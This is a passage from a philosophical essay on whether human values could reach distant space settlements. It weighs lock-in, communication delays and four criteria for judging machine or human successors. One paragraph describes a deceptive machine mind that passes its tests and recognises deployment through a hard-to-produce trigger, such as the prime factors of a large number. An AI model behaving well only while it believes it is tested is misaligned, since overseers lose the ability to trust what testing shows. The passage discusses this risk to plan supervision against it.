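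The probabilities that define lock-in are roughly those an observer would give after watching millions of similar civilizations, so lock-in doesn't depend on what anyone on Earth expects. Finnveden and colleagues' examples include human extinction and the point at which many independent groups have sent settlers in different directions and can never again coordinate. Launching the ships could therefore lock in part of the future even if nobody aboard had fixed values.

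They admit that their definition doesn't separate rash decisions from wise ones. It covers both a society that froze its first guess about what is good and one that remains open to argument but has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Both could meet the content criterion, but only the second has much chance of meeting the reflection criterion.

### Whether early settlers keep what they take

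In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers the objection that the effects of anything people do now will disappear over millions of years. One of his examples is the settlement of space. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first owners could keep them indefinitely, and the initial division would continue to matter. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. He thinks the division could come soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. Sending small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

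MacAskill thinks defenders would more likely than not have the advantage, but he isn't confident. Attackers would have to move equipment across many light years, probably in full view. Defenders could move their property at random, or surround themselves with dust, which would cause nuclear explosions when a very fast craft hit it. They could also threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

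The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about war between two galaxies whose technology has reached its limits. Anyone firing a laser at us from Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, would be aiming at positions that were 5 million years out of date when the beam arrived. He makes an exception for young civilizations, which keep nearly everything near stars with predictable orbits and could fall to a first strike. Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

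Distance protects neighbouring stars much less than neighbouring galaxies. If a space habitat changed its speed by one kilometre a second, a shot from Andromeda could miss it by 17 light years. A shot from the distance of Proxima would miss by at most 270 million kilometres, less than twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Nearby targets would also get less warning. If someone ten light years away launched a missile at 99% of the speed of light, the defenders would see the launch only about five weeks before the missile hit. The essayist Gwern describes interstellar war as one in which solar systems don't see fast ships until it is too late. MacAskill's assumption is plausible, but weakest for a settlement that has only just landed.

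The owners of a star system could also keep it while their values changed. MacAskill points out that ideas could still spread where ownership never changed, so an advantage for defenders would not lock in values on its own.

### Whether values could last forever

Even a small yearly risk of losing a set of values makes the loss certain in the end, unless the risk falls quickly enough. If h(t) is the risk per year at time t, the chance that the values survive until time T is exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt). The table shows three settlements that all start with a risk of 0.1% a year.

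| Yearly risk of losing the values | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive 100,000 years | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | almost none | 0% |
| Falls as 1/(1,000 + t) | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Halves every 1,000 years | 49% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The second and third settlements look almost the same after 1,000 years, but only the third has any chance of keeping its values permanently. A check at a fixed date can therefore miss the difference that matters most in the long run. MacAskill suggests that the risk could fall through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then for the forty after that, and so on.

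Hanson is sceptical of permanent stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he reviewed MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and objected that an AI's values wouldn't be stable just because it could live forever. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it changes and decays. Hanson added that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years, so permanent lock-in isn't at stake.

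Hanson's examples show that long life doesn't guarantee stable values. They are weaker evidence about a settlement that stores its founders' minds with error correction and keeps consulting them, because no firm or city has been able to do that. Finnveden and colleagues' definition can still cover a lock-in that lasts a billion years and ends when an alien civilization arrives. But Hanson is right to resist the word "forever", and anyone who needs to judge the outcome should choose a finite period.

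### How old the news is

A judge on Earth has to wait for news from any of these dates. Proxima Centauri is 4.24 light years away, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to get there. Its first report from there would reach Earth about 47 years after launch, when an engineer who launched it at 30 would be 77. The table ignores the time a ship needs to speed up and slow down.

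| Distance in light years | Years from launch to arrival | Years from launch to first report on Earth | Years from launch to a report on the settlement's 1,000th year | Years between a question from Earth and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.24 | 42 | 47 | 1,047 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |

The observer changes during the wait too. After 2,000 years, the people who receive an answer might share less than half the culture of those who asked the question. Choosing an observer also means choosing a standard, because these people could judge the answer by the standard the founders wrote down or by their own, and might reach opposite verdicts.

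An observer at the destination would have current information, but might belong to the settlement and want to praise it. Telescopes could provide evidence independent of the settlers. Millidge estimates that a group of linked telescopes about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun could make out features one kilometre across in Andromeda. By the same proportion, a group about 25,000 kilometres wide, or twice the width of the Earth, could do this at Proxima if it collected enough light. People on Earth could then see whether machines had mined a valley they had promised to leave alone, but not what the machines thought about it.

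### Settlements that can never reply

Within our own galaxy, an observer who waits long enough can get an answer, as long as somebody sends one. Between distant galaxies, an answer may never arrive, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist Olson (2022) calculated how much of a civilization could still signal its home galaxy if it spread in every direction at a constant speed.

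He treats distance as a budget. Light that leaves here today can only ever reach places that are now within R, about 16.6 billion light years. Suppose a ship travels at a fraction v of the speed of light to a galaxy that is now at distance d. The journey uses up d/v of the budget, since light could have gone that far in the same time, and each later message between the two galaxies uses up another d. The settlers and their home can therefore send n messages, one after another, only if

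d/v + nd ≤ R.

The furthest settlement that can send n messages is at distance vR/(1 + vn). Setting n = 0 gives vR, the furthest distance the ships can ever reach. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the share of all settled space within vR/(1 + vn) is 1/(1 + vn)³.

| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Share of settled space that can never send a report home | Share that can never send a report and receive a reply |
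|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 42% |
| 26% | 50% | 72% |
| 50% | 70% | 88% |
| Almost 100% | 88% | 96% |

This limit doesn't apply within the Local Group, the galaxies that gravity binds to ours, including Andromeda. For the nearest galaxies outside the group, the limit is high. Settlers in NGC 300, about 6 million light years away, could have a conversation of about 2,770 messages. The figures depend on the standard account of the universe's expansion staying roughly correct.

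Olson compares settling the region beyond the limit to settling the inside of a black hole. A ruler who cared only about events at home would gain nothing from it. People who settled the region anyway would have to care about it for its own sake, as they might care about great-great-grandchildren they will never meet. They could send advice, because a message that left soon after the ship would overtake it, but they would never learn whether anyone had followed the advice.

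### Tests before launch and reports after arrival

Testing before launch avoids the wait, and bad results can still stop the mission. Engineers could put thousands of copies of a machine mind through simulated crises, and might be able to examine its internal workings as well as its answers.

However, a machine can pass every test and still make mistakes later. Suppose it passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 95% confidence, the engineers can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million decisions. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. To lower the limit to one in a million, the engineers would need about three million tests without a failure.

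The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the decisions the machine will face. Engineers on Earth can invent disputes about water on a strange planet, but their tests will resemble Earth more than the destination, and they can't reproduce some conditions at all. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions experiences too long to simulate easily, and inputs that are easy to recognize but hard to produce. For example, a deceitful machine might behave well until somebody showed it the two primes that multiply to give a certain number hundreds of digits long. The machine could check the multiplication at once, but its testers' computers wouldn't be powerful enough to find the primes. If the settlement built computers that could, centuries later, and showed the machine the primes, it could detect that the tests were over. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a machine whenever it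 meets an input unlike any in its tests, which would require trustworthy supervisors at the destination.

Reports sent after arrival cover decisions the settlement has actually made at its destination, but the settlement chooses what to send, and the reports may reach Earth too late for anyone there to act on them. Launch tests are therefore better for deciding whether to go, and reports are better for finding out whether that decision was right.

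| Criterion | What people can check at launch | What they need reports to check | What a distant observer could never check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the stored values are intact and the machines apply them in tests | Whether those in control still act on them | Whether those in control want these things for their own sake, if a convincing imitation would look the same |
| Reflection | Whether the machines respond to good arguments and reject bad ones | What changed the settlement's values, and who could object | Whether the recorded reasons were the real ones, if nothing gives the difference away |
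| Descent | Whether the first minds learned from a human culture | Whether each generation learned from the one before | Whether the chain broke at a point that left no records or traces |
| Endorsement | Whether people approve of the mission as planned | Whether people on Earth approve of what it became | Whether the dead founders would have approved of it |

### Questions nobody can answer and questions with no answer

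No signal from a settlement beyond Olson's limit can reach Earth, so nobody here can find out whether it tortures prisoners. The question still has an answer, which the prisoners know.

Other questions have no answer, however much anyone knows. One is whether the settler who copied herself before an election broke the founders' rule of one vote per person. Even with a complete record of every copy and ballot, someone would still have to decide what "person" means.

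We can tell the two kinds of question apart by imagining an observer who knows every fact about the settlement, past and future. If she could answer a question, we only lack evidence, but if she would first have to ask what we meant, the question has no answer yet.

There may or may not be a definite answer to whether the founders would have approved of a settlement. If they would have rejected a settlement that tortures children no matter how anyone described it, there is an answer, even though they are no longer alive to give it. But they might have approved of another settlement after one accurate summary and rejected it after a different one. In that case, there is no single answer until somebody chooses the summary.

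## Applying the four criteria to the six cases

Someone has to choose a version of each criterion before judging cases A to F, because a loose version and a strict one can give opposite verdicts on the same facts. The verdicts in the table use these versions, which fall between the extremes:

- Content: the minds in control hold a short list of required values, weigh them roughly as some humans do, and act on them. The list is the one Yudkowsky suggested, of free and conscious beings with enjoyable, varied lives.
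- Reflection: the minds respond to considerations that move humans, such as suffering and broken promises, and anyone a decision affects can object to it.
- Descent: the first minds took over a large part of some human culture, and each later generation learned most of its culture from the one before.
- Endorsement: a panel chosen by lot from people alive in 2026 approves of the minds as successors who live there and govern the place, about as often as it would approve of a comparable human settlement.

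The date of judgment is 1,000 years after landing for B and C, and the year the first children turn 40 for D. The other cases stand as described.

| Case | Content | Reflection | Descent | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unplayed disc | No | No | No | No |
| B: machines with a fixed list | Yes | No | Open | Doubtful |
| C: machines that reason as humans do | Open | Yes | Likely | Open |
| D: children without human culture | Likely, in part | Likely | No | Likely |
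| E: machine civilization 10,000 years old | Unlikely | Open | Yes | Doubtful |
| F: aliens who prize what we prize | Yes | Open | No | Not as successors |

"Open" means the description leaves out a fact that would decide the matter. The endorsement column is mostly guesswork, because nobody has put these cases to a panel.

### Verdicts that aren't obvious

The disc in case A fails all four criteria because nobody is there, but a carelessly worded criterion could let it pass. In standard logic, "every mind there holds human values" is true of a place with no minds, just as "every unicorn in Lisbon is white" is true because there are no unicorns. Each criterion therefore has to require at least one mind there. A stranger who found and played the disc would learn some greetings and music, which is far less than a large part of a culture.

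Case B meets the content criterion if its makers wrote a suitable list and the machines treat the items as ends. It may later stop meeting that criterion, because the settlement will face disputes its makers never imagined. B fails the reflection criterion because its machines can never conclude that an item on the list was a mistake. They could still argue about what the items mean, as judges do with a constitution that nobody can amend. But the more freely they reinterpret the list, the less it preserves what its makers meant.

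B would count as descending from human culture if its machines learned to understand the list from millions of human books, but not if they received only the list. A panel might accept either kind of machine as a caretaker and still refuse to let an unchangeable list govern forever.

As described, Case C meets the reflection criterion, as long as those affected can object. After 1,000 years its minds may still hold every listed value, or they may have argued themselves out of several, perhaps only because they heard the arguments in an unlucky order. Case C probably meets the descent criterion too, because the machines that can now discuss values in human terms learned to do so from human text.

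Case D is the hardest to imagine accurately. If the machines speak a human language to the children, they pass on much of human culture with it, and the case is no longer the one described. If they don't, the children would probably invent a language, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when new schools brought them together around 1980. But those children had families and a society, so their success is only weak evidence about children raised by machines. Even the machines' habits, such as how they comfort a baby or stop a fight, would carry some of their designers' culture.

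The children would have human feelings and needs, so they would probably come to care about fair shares and loyalty, and to argue about both. Curry and colleagues found approval of fair sharing and loyalty in all parts of the world. But every society they studied had inherited a culture, so their results can't show what people would value without one. A panel might approve of the children as successors while condemning the people who sent them, but the endorsement criterion concerns only the children.

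In case E, a visitor recognizes none of the civilization's aims, but those aims could still serve values the visitor would recognize. A medieval monk who saw a laboratory breeding mosquitoes would hardly guess that its staff wanted to save children from malaria. The content verdict is therefore "unlikely" instead of "no". E passes on descent because each generation taught the next, even though the retention calculation suggests that almost nothing of the original culture may remain.

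Case F passes on content if the aliens' kindness extends beyond their own nest and they weigh their values roughly as humans do. They aren't successors, because they live on their own world and don't take over from anyone, though a panel might welcome them as neighbours. F also raises a problem with the wording of the question, because the values are there even though nobody brought them.

No two columns of the table are the same, so none of the criteria can stand in for another. An inspector who judged content by descent, because descent is often easier to trace, would probably be wrong about both E and F.

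### Rating the criteria

The table rates each version against the four conditions for a usable criterion. The last column covers the fourth condition, that a criterion should track something people care about, by listing the wish each version serves.

| Version | Excludes plain failures? | Could human settlers pass? | Could someone check it? | Wish it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, loose: "care, fairness, curiosity" | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
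| Content, strict: the exact values of one year | Yes | No | Partly | To preserve one moment |
| Content, middle | Yes | Yes | Partly, by repeated tests | That certain goods exist there |
| Reflection, loose: any reasoned change of values | No | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Reflection, strict: a full human life | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | To preserve the human condition |
| Reflection, middle | Yes | Yes | Partly, from records | That minds can correct their mistakes |
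| Descent, loose: any causal chain | No | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Descent, strict: close resemblance after 10,000 years | Yes | No | Yes, with records | To be remembered |
| Descent, middle | Yes | Yes | Yes, with records | To have heirs |
| Endorsement, loose: each generation approves of the next | No | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Endorsement, strict: every informed human agrees | Yes | No | No | To force nothing on anyone |
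| Endorsement, middle | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a planned mission | To have heirs we could be proud of |

The loose version of every criterion admits something absurd, such as the rulers who choose their victims by fair lottery, the machine that deleted mercy, the crater or the faster paperclip-maker. The strict versions of content, descent and endorsement would exclude ordinary people. The middle versions avoid both problems, but some are better than others.

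Descent is the easiest of the middle versions to check when records survive, but torturers with an unbroken line of descent would satisfy it. Content excludes them only if the list of values or its weights rule out what they do, and an observer has to keep testing whether those in control still hold those values. Reflection depends on records that a settlement could fake, and a settlement that met this standard could still reach a cruel conclusion.

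The endorsement criterion is flawed because the panel compares the machines with a human settlement, so humans pass automatically. If 12% of the panel approved of the humans and 11% approved of the machines, the machines would pass too, even though most of the panel had rejected both. The organizers should also require a minimum level of approval, such as half the panel.

### Combining criteria

Someone who shares several of these wishes may want to combine criteria, most simply by requiring all of them. The International Astronomical Union did this when it defined a planet in 2006. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto lost its status under this definition, and the other eight planets kept theirs.

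Requiring all four criteria works less well for settlements. Cases A, B, D and F each fail at least one criterion outright, and E probably fails on content, so only C has a reasonable chance of meeting all four. Human settlers could easily fail as well. If they had an independent 80% chance of meeting each criterion, they would meet all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Requiring a settlement to meet only one criterion has the opposite fault. If the chances were independent, a settlement with a 20% chance of meeting each criterion would meet at least one 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). In practice the chances are related, since a settlement that inherited our culture is more likely to share our values, and this makes both problems smaller. But if one criterion is enough, a settlement can also qualify through a loophole in any of the four.

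A third approach is to set a minimum on one criterion and judge by another. For example, a settlement might have to descend from human culture and also keep two protected values: that nobody holds a mind in pain against its will, and that at least some conscious minds are glad to be alive. Suppose the visitor to E learns that its people have kept both, though everything else about them remains baffling.

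| Rule | E: machine civilization | F: alien society |
|---|---|---|
| Meet all four criteria | Probably fails, on content | Fails, on descent |
| Meet any one criterion | Passes, by descent | Passes, by content |
| Descent plus the two protected values | Passes | Fails |
| The full content list, with descent used only for ranking | Probably fails | Passes, but ranks below a similar settlement with human ancestry |

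The facts about E and F are the same in every row. A person who wants heirs will find the third rule sensible, while one who wants certain goods to exist, whoever brings them about, will prefer the fourth. The third rule also gives human settlers more room to change than the full content list does, because it protects two values rather than a complete account of a good life. But whoever chooses the two values could leave out one that turns out to be essential, which is a serious risk if value is fragile.

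Counting how many criteria favour each settlement looks fairer, but it can produce a circle. Take B, D and E, leave endorsement aside, and treat "open" as better than "no" but worse than "likely":

- Content ranks B above D, and D above E.
- Reflection ranks D above E, and E above B.
- Descent ranks E above B, and B above D.

B beats D, D beats E, and E beats B, each by two criteria to one. The same cycle can occur in elections, where it is known as Condorcet's paradox. Because counting criteria can't always produce a winner, somebody has to decide that one criterion matters more than another.

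### Whether one criterion is correct

Perhaps no criterion is correct, because people who ask the question care about different things. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter raises this difficulty in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) when he asks which values or qualities should survive, and whether "we" means all humans or whichever species or government is dominant when someone asks. He wonders whether the answer might be diversity, or the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe. The aliens of case F would satisfy the second possibility without our help if they are conscious.

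People who plan long projects have different aims too. *Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?* (2018) distinguishes between projects with cultural value, which let descendants appreciate the culture they came from, and projects with informational value, which add knowledge that later generations can use to solve major problems. E fails by the first aim because its inhabitants seem to have no use for the culture they came from, but it could be a great success by the second.

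Writers on human extinction have met the same problem. In *Cuatro conceptos clave en la ética existencial del cuidado de la salud* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres notes that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to contradictory conclusions. Torres separates three of them in a 2023 article for Salon. Terminal extinction happens if our species dies out forever, final extinction if it also leaves no successors, and normative extinction if it leaves successors that lack some important attribute.

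If no humans are left anywhere when the visitor reaches E, terminal extinction has occurred but final extinction has not. Nobody can say whether normative extinction has occurred until someone specifies which attribute matters. Software copies of human minds are similarly hard to classify. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the question of whether humanity is extinct if such copies carry on after the last biological human has died.

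A person can still choose a criterion that doesn't suit what she wants. Someone who fears cruelty, for example, chooses badly if she judges by descent alone, because a cruel civilization can pass that test. A few verdicts are also so obvious that nearly everyone would require a criterion to give them. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) gives the example of defining hardness for minerals, where any definition that makes diamonds soft has failed. Similarly, a criterion that counts a landing crater as the arrival of human values has failed, no matter who uses it.

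The word "reach" in the question also favours including descent, because it suggests that something travelled, and "values" favours content, because it suggests that somebody holds them. A short list of protected values combined with descent fits both words, so it is a better default than any single criterion for someone who hasn't yet decided what they want. A person who would be just as happy with the aliens should drop the descent requirement, and would do better to ask whether there is kindness around other stars than whether human values have reached them.

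### What choosing a criterion can achieve

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one "explication". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* lists his four criteria for the new concept: it should be similar enough to the old one to replace it, more exact, fruitful for further inquiry, and as simple as the other three criteria allow. Each is a matter of degree. For example, the everyday word "fish" had covered whales, but biologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded whales because it was more useful in their work.

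Carnap's similarity requirement resembles the condition that a criterion must track what people care about, though his list has no equivalent of the condition that human settlers must be able to meet the criterion. Physicists find the concept of an ideal gas useful even though no real gas fits it exactly. But a person who wants to know what difference machines make to a settlement needs human settlers for comparison, so a standard that nobody could meet would not help her.

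Carnap's approach allows several replacements for different purposes, with no single correct one. Separating them can prevent bad arguments. Carnap found that saying evidence "confirms" a theory can mean either that the theory is probable given the evidence or that the evidence makes it more probable than before. A falling barometer might raise the chance of rain from 10% to 30%, which confirms rain only in the second sense, since rain is still unlikely. People who mixed the two ideas could derive the absurd result that every statement confirms every other.

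People can easily make a similar mistake when they talk about distant settlements. Someone might argue that because the machines learned from us, they have our values, and that we should therefore be glad for them to succeed us. This argument moves from descent to content and then to endorsement, and neither step follows. The researcher at the New York symposium who would accept the end of humanity seems to have reasoned this way. Once each claim has its own criterion, an opponent can ask for evidence at each step.

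P. F. Strawson objected that explication can change the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. *Changing the Subject* (Sundell 2020) puts the complaint as follows: answering a different question leaves the original one unanswered. A space agency would be open to this objection if it defined arrival as "an unbroken chain of teaching" and then announced that human values had reached a planet of torturers.

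Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs a thin slice uses a microtome, an instrument made for the purpose, and nobody accuses him of dodging the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher defends explication but thinks this comparison fails, because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson was talking about people who want to understand the ordinary concept itself.

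Both sides have a point, because people ask about distant settlements for different reasons. An agency choosing between two missions needs a test it can apply, which an exact criterion provides. A person who is troubled by the thought of E, and can't say why, needs to understand what is troubling her. Being told that E passes on descent won't help her with that, but noticing that E passes on descent and probably fails on content might.

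Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, suggests a way to keep both uses. He distinguishes full explication, in which the exact concept replaces the old one, from partial explication, in which people use the two side by side. Strawson's charge that explication changes the subject applies mainly to full explication. An agency could therefore publish its verdict under each criterion while people kept using "human values" in its ordinary sense, and they could still say that the verdicts had missed something.

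Researchers could also measure how well each criterion fits ordinary judgments. Pinder describes an experiment in which the philosopher Jonah Schupbach told people how many black and white balls two urns contained, then drew balls from one of them without saying which. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the results so far. One formula for explanatory power came closer to their ratings, on average, than rival formulas. Researchers could similarly describe cases A to F to a large sample of people, ask whether human values had arrived in each, and see which criterion best predicted the answers.

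Such a survey would show what people mean by the phrase, but not what they ought to want. If most people said yes to F, a person who cares about heirs would have no reason to change her mind. Even a well-chosen criterion can't determine which wish is better, or whether anyone should be glad that a settlement meets it. Nor can we use a criterion to show that it is the right one to choose, because it will always look right by its own standard.

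Sometimes nobody needs an exact criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that diplomats can find ambiguity useful. Two governments might agree to launch a ship "to carry human values to the stars" because the phrase lets one think of heirs and the other of ideals. Their disagreement would matter only when they had to decide what to put on board.

### The questions to answer first

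Brun turns Carnap's method into a four-step procedure: identify the task, set the conditions a new concept must meet, introduce the concept, and assess how well it does. He expects people to go back and forth between the steps. The questions below apply these steps to settlements, and the sample answers come from an imaginary donor who wants less cruelty in the universe.

1. Does anything depend on the verdict? If not, vague words will do. The donor has to decide whether to pay for a second ship.
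2. What is supposed to survive, and must it have come from us? She wants minds that treat one another gently, and wouldn't mind if they were aliens.
3. Is it enough for someone to record the value or hold it, or must it also be in control, or realized? She wants it realized. None of the four criteria guarantees that, since even well-meaning rulers can fail to prevent cruelty.
4. Whose values count? She uses her own and says so, instead of calling them humanity's.
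5. Which outcome would be a plain failure, and which ordinary human settlement should pass? A settlement that tortures its children must fail. One with courts, some crime and the usual unkindness must pass. She answers this before choosing a criterion, so that she can't adjust her examples to suit it.
6. Which criterion will decide, in which version, and combined with what? She requires that those in control reject cruelty and that cruelty is no more common than in the human settlement she named. She ignores descent.
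7. What period will the verdict cover, and who will judge it from where? She chooses the first 500 years and a panel on Earth, which will receive all its news years late.
8. What evidence would change the verdict, and what is the verdict if no evidence comes? She wants records of how the settlement treats its prisoners, including the prisoners' own complaints. If the settlement falls silent, her answer will be that she doesn't know.
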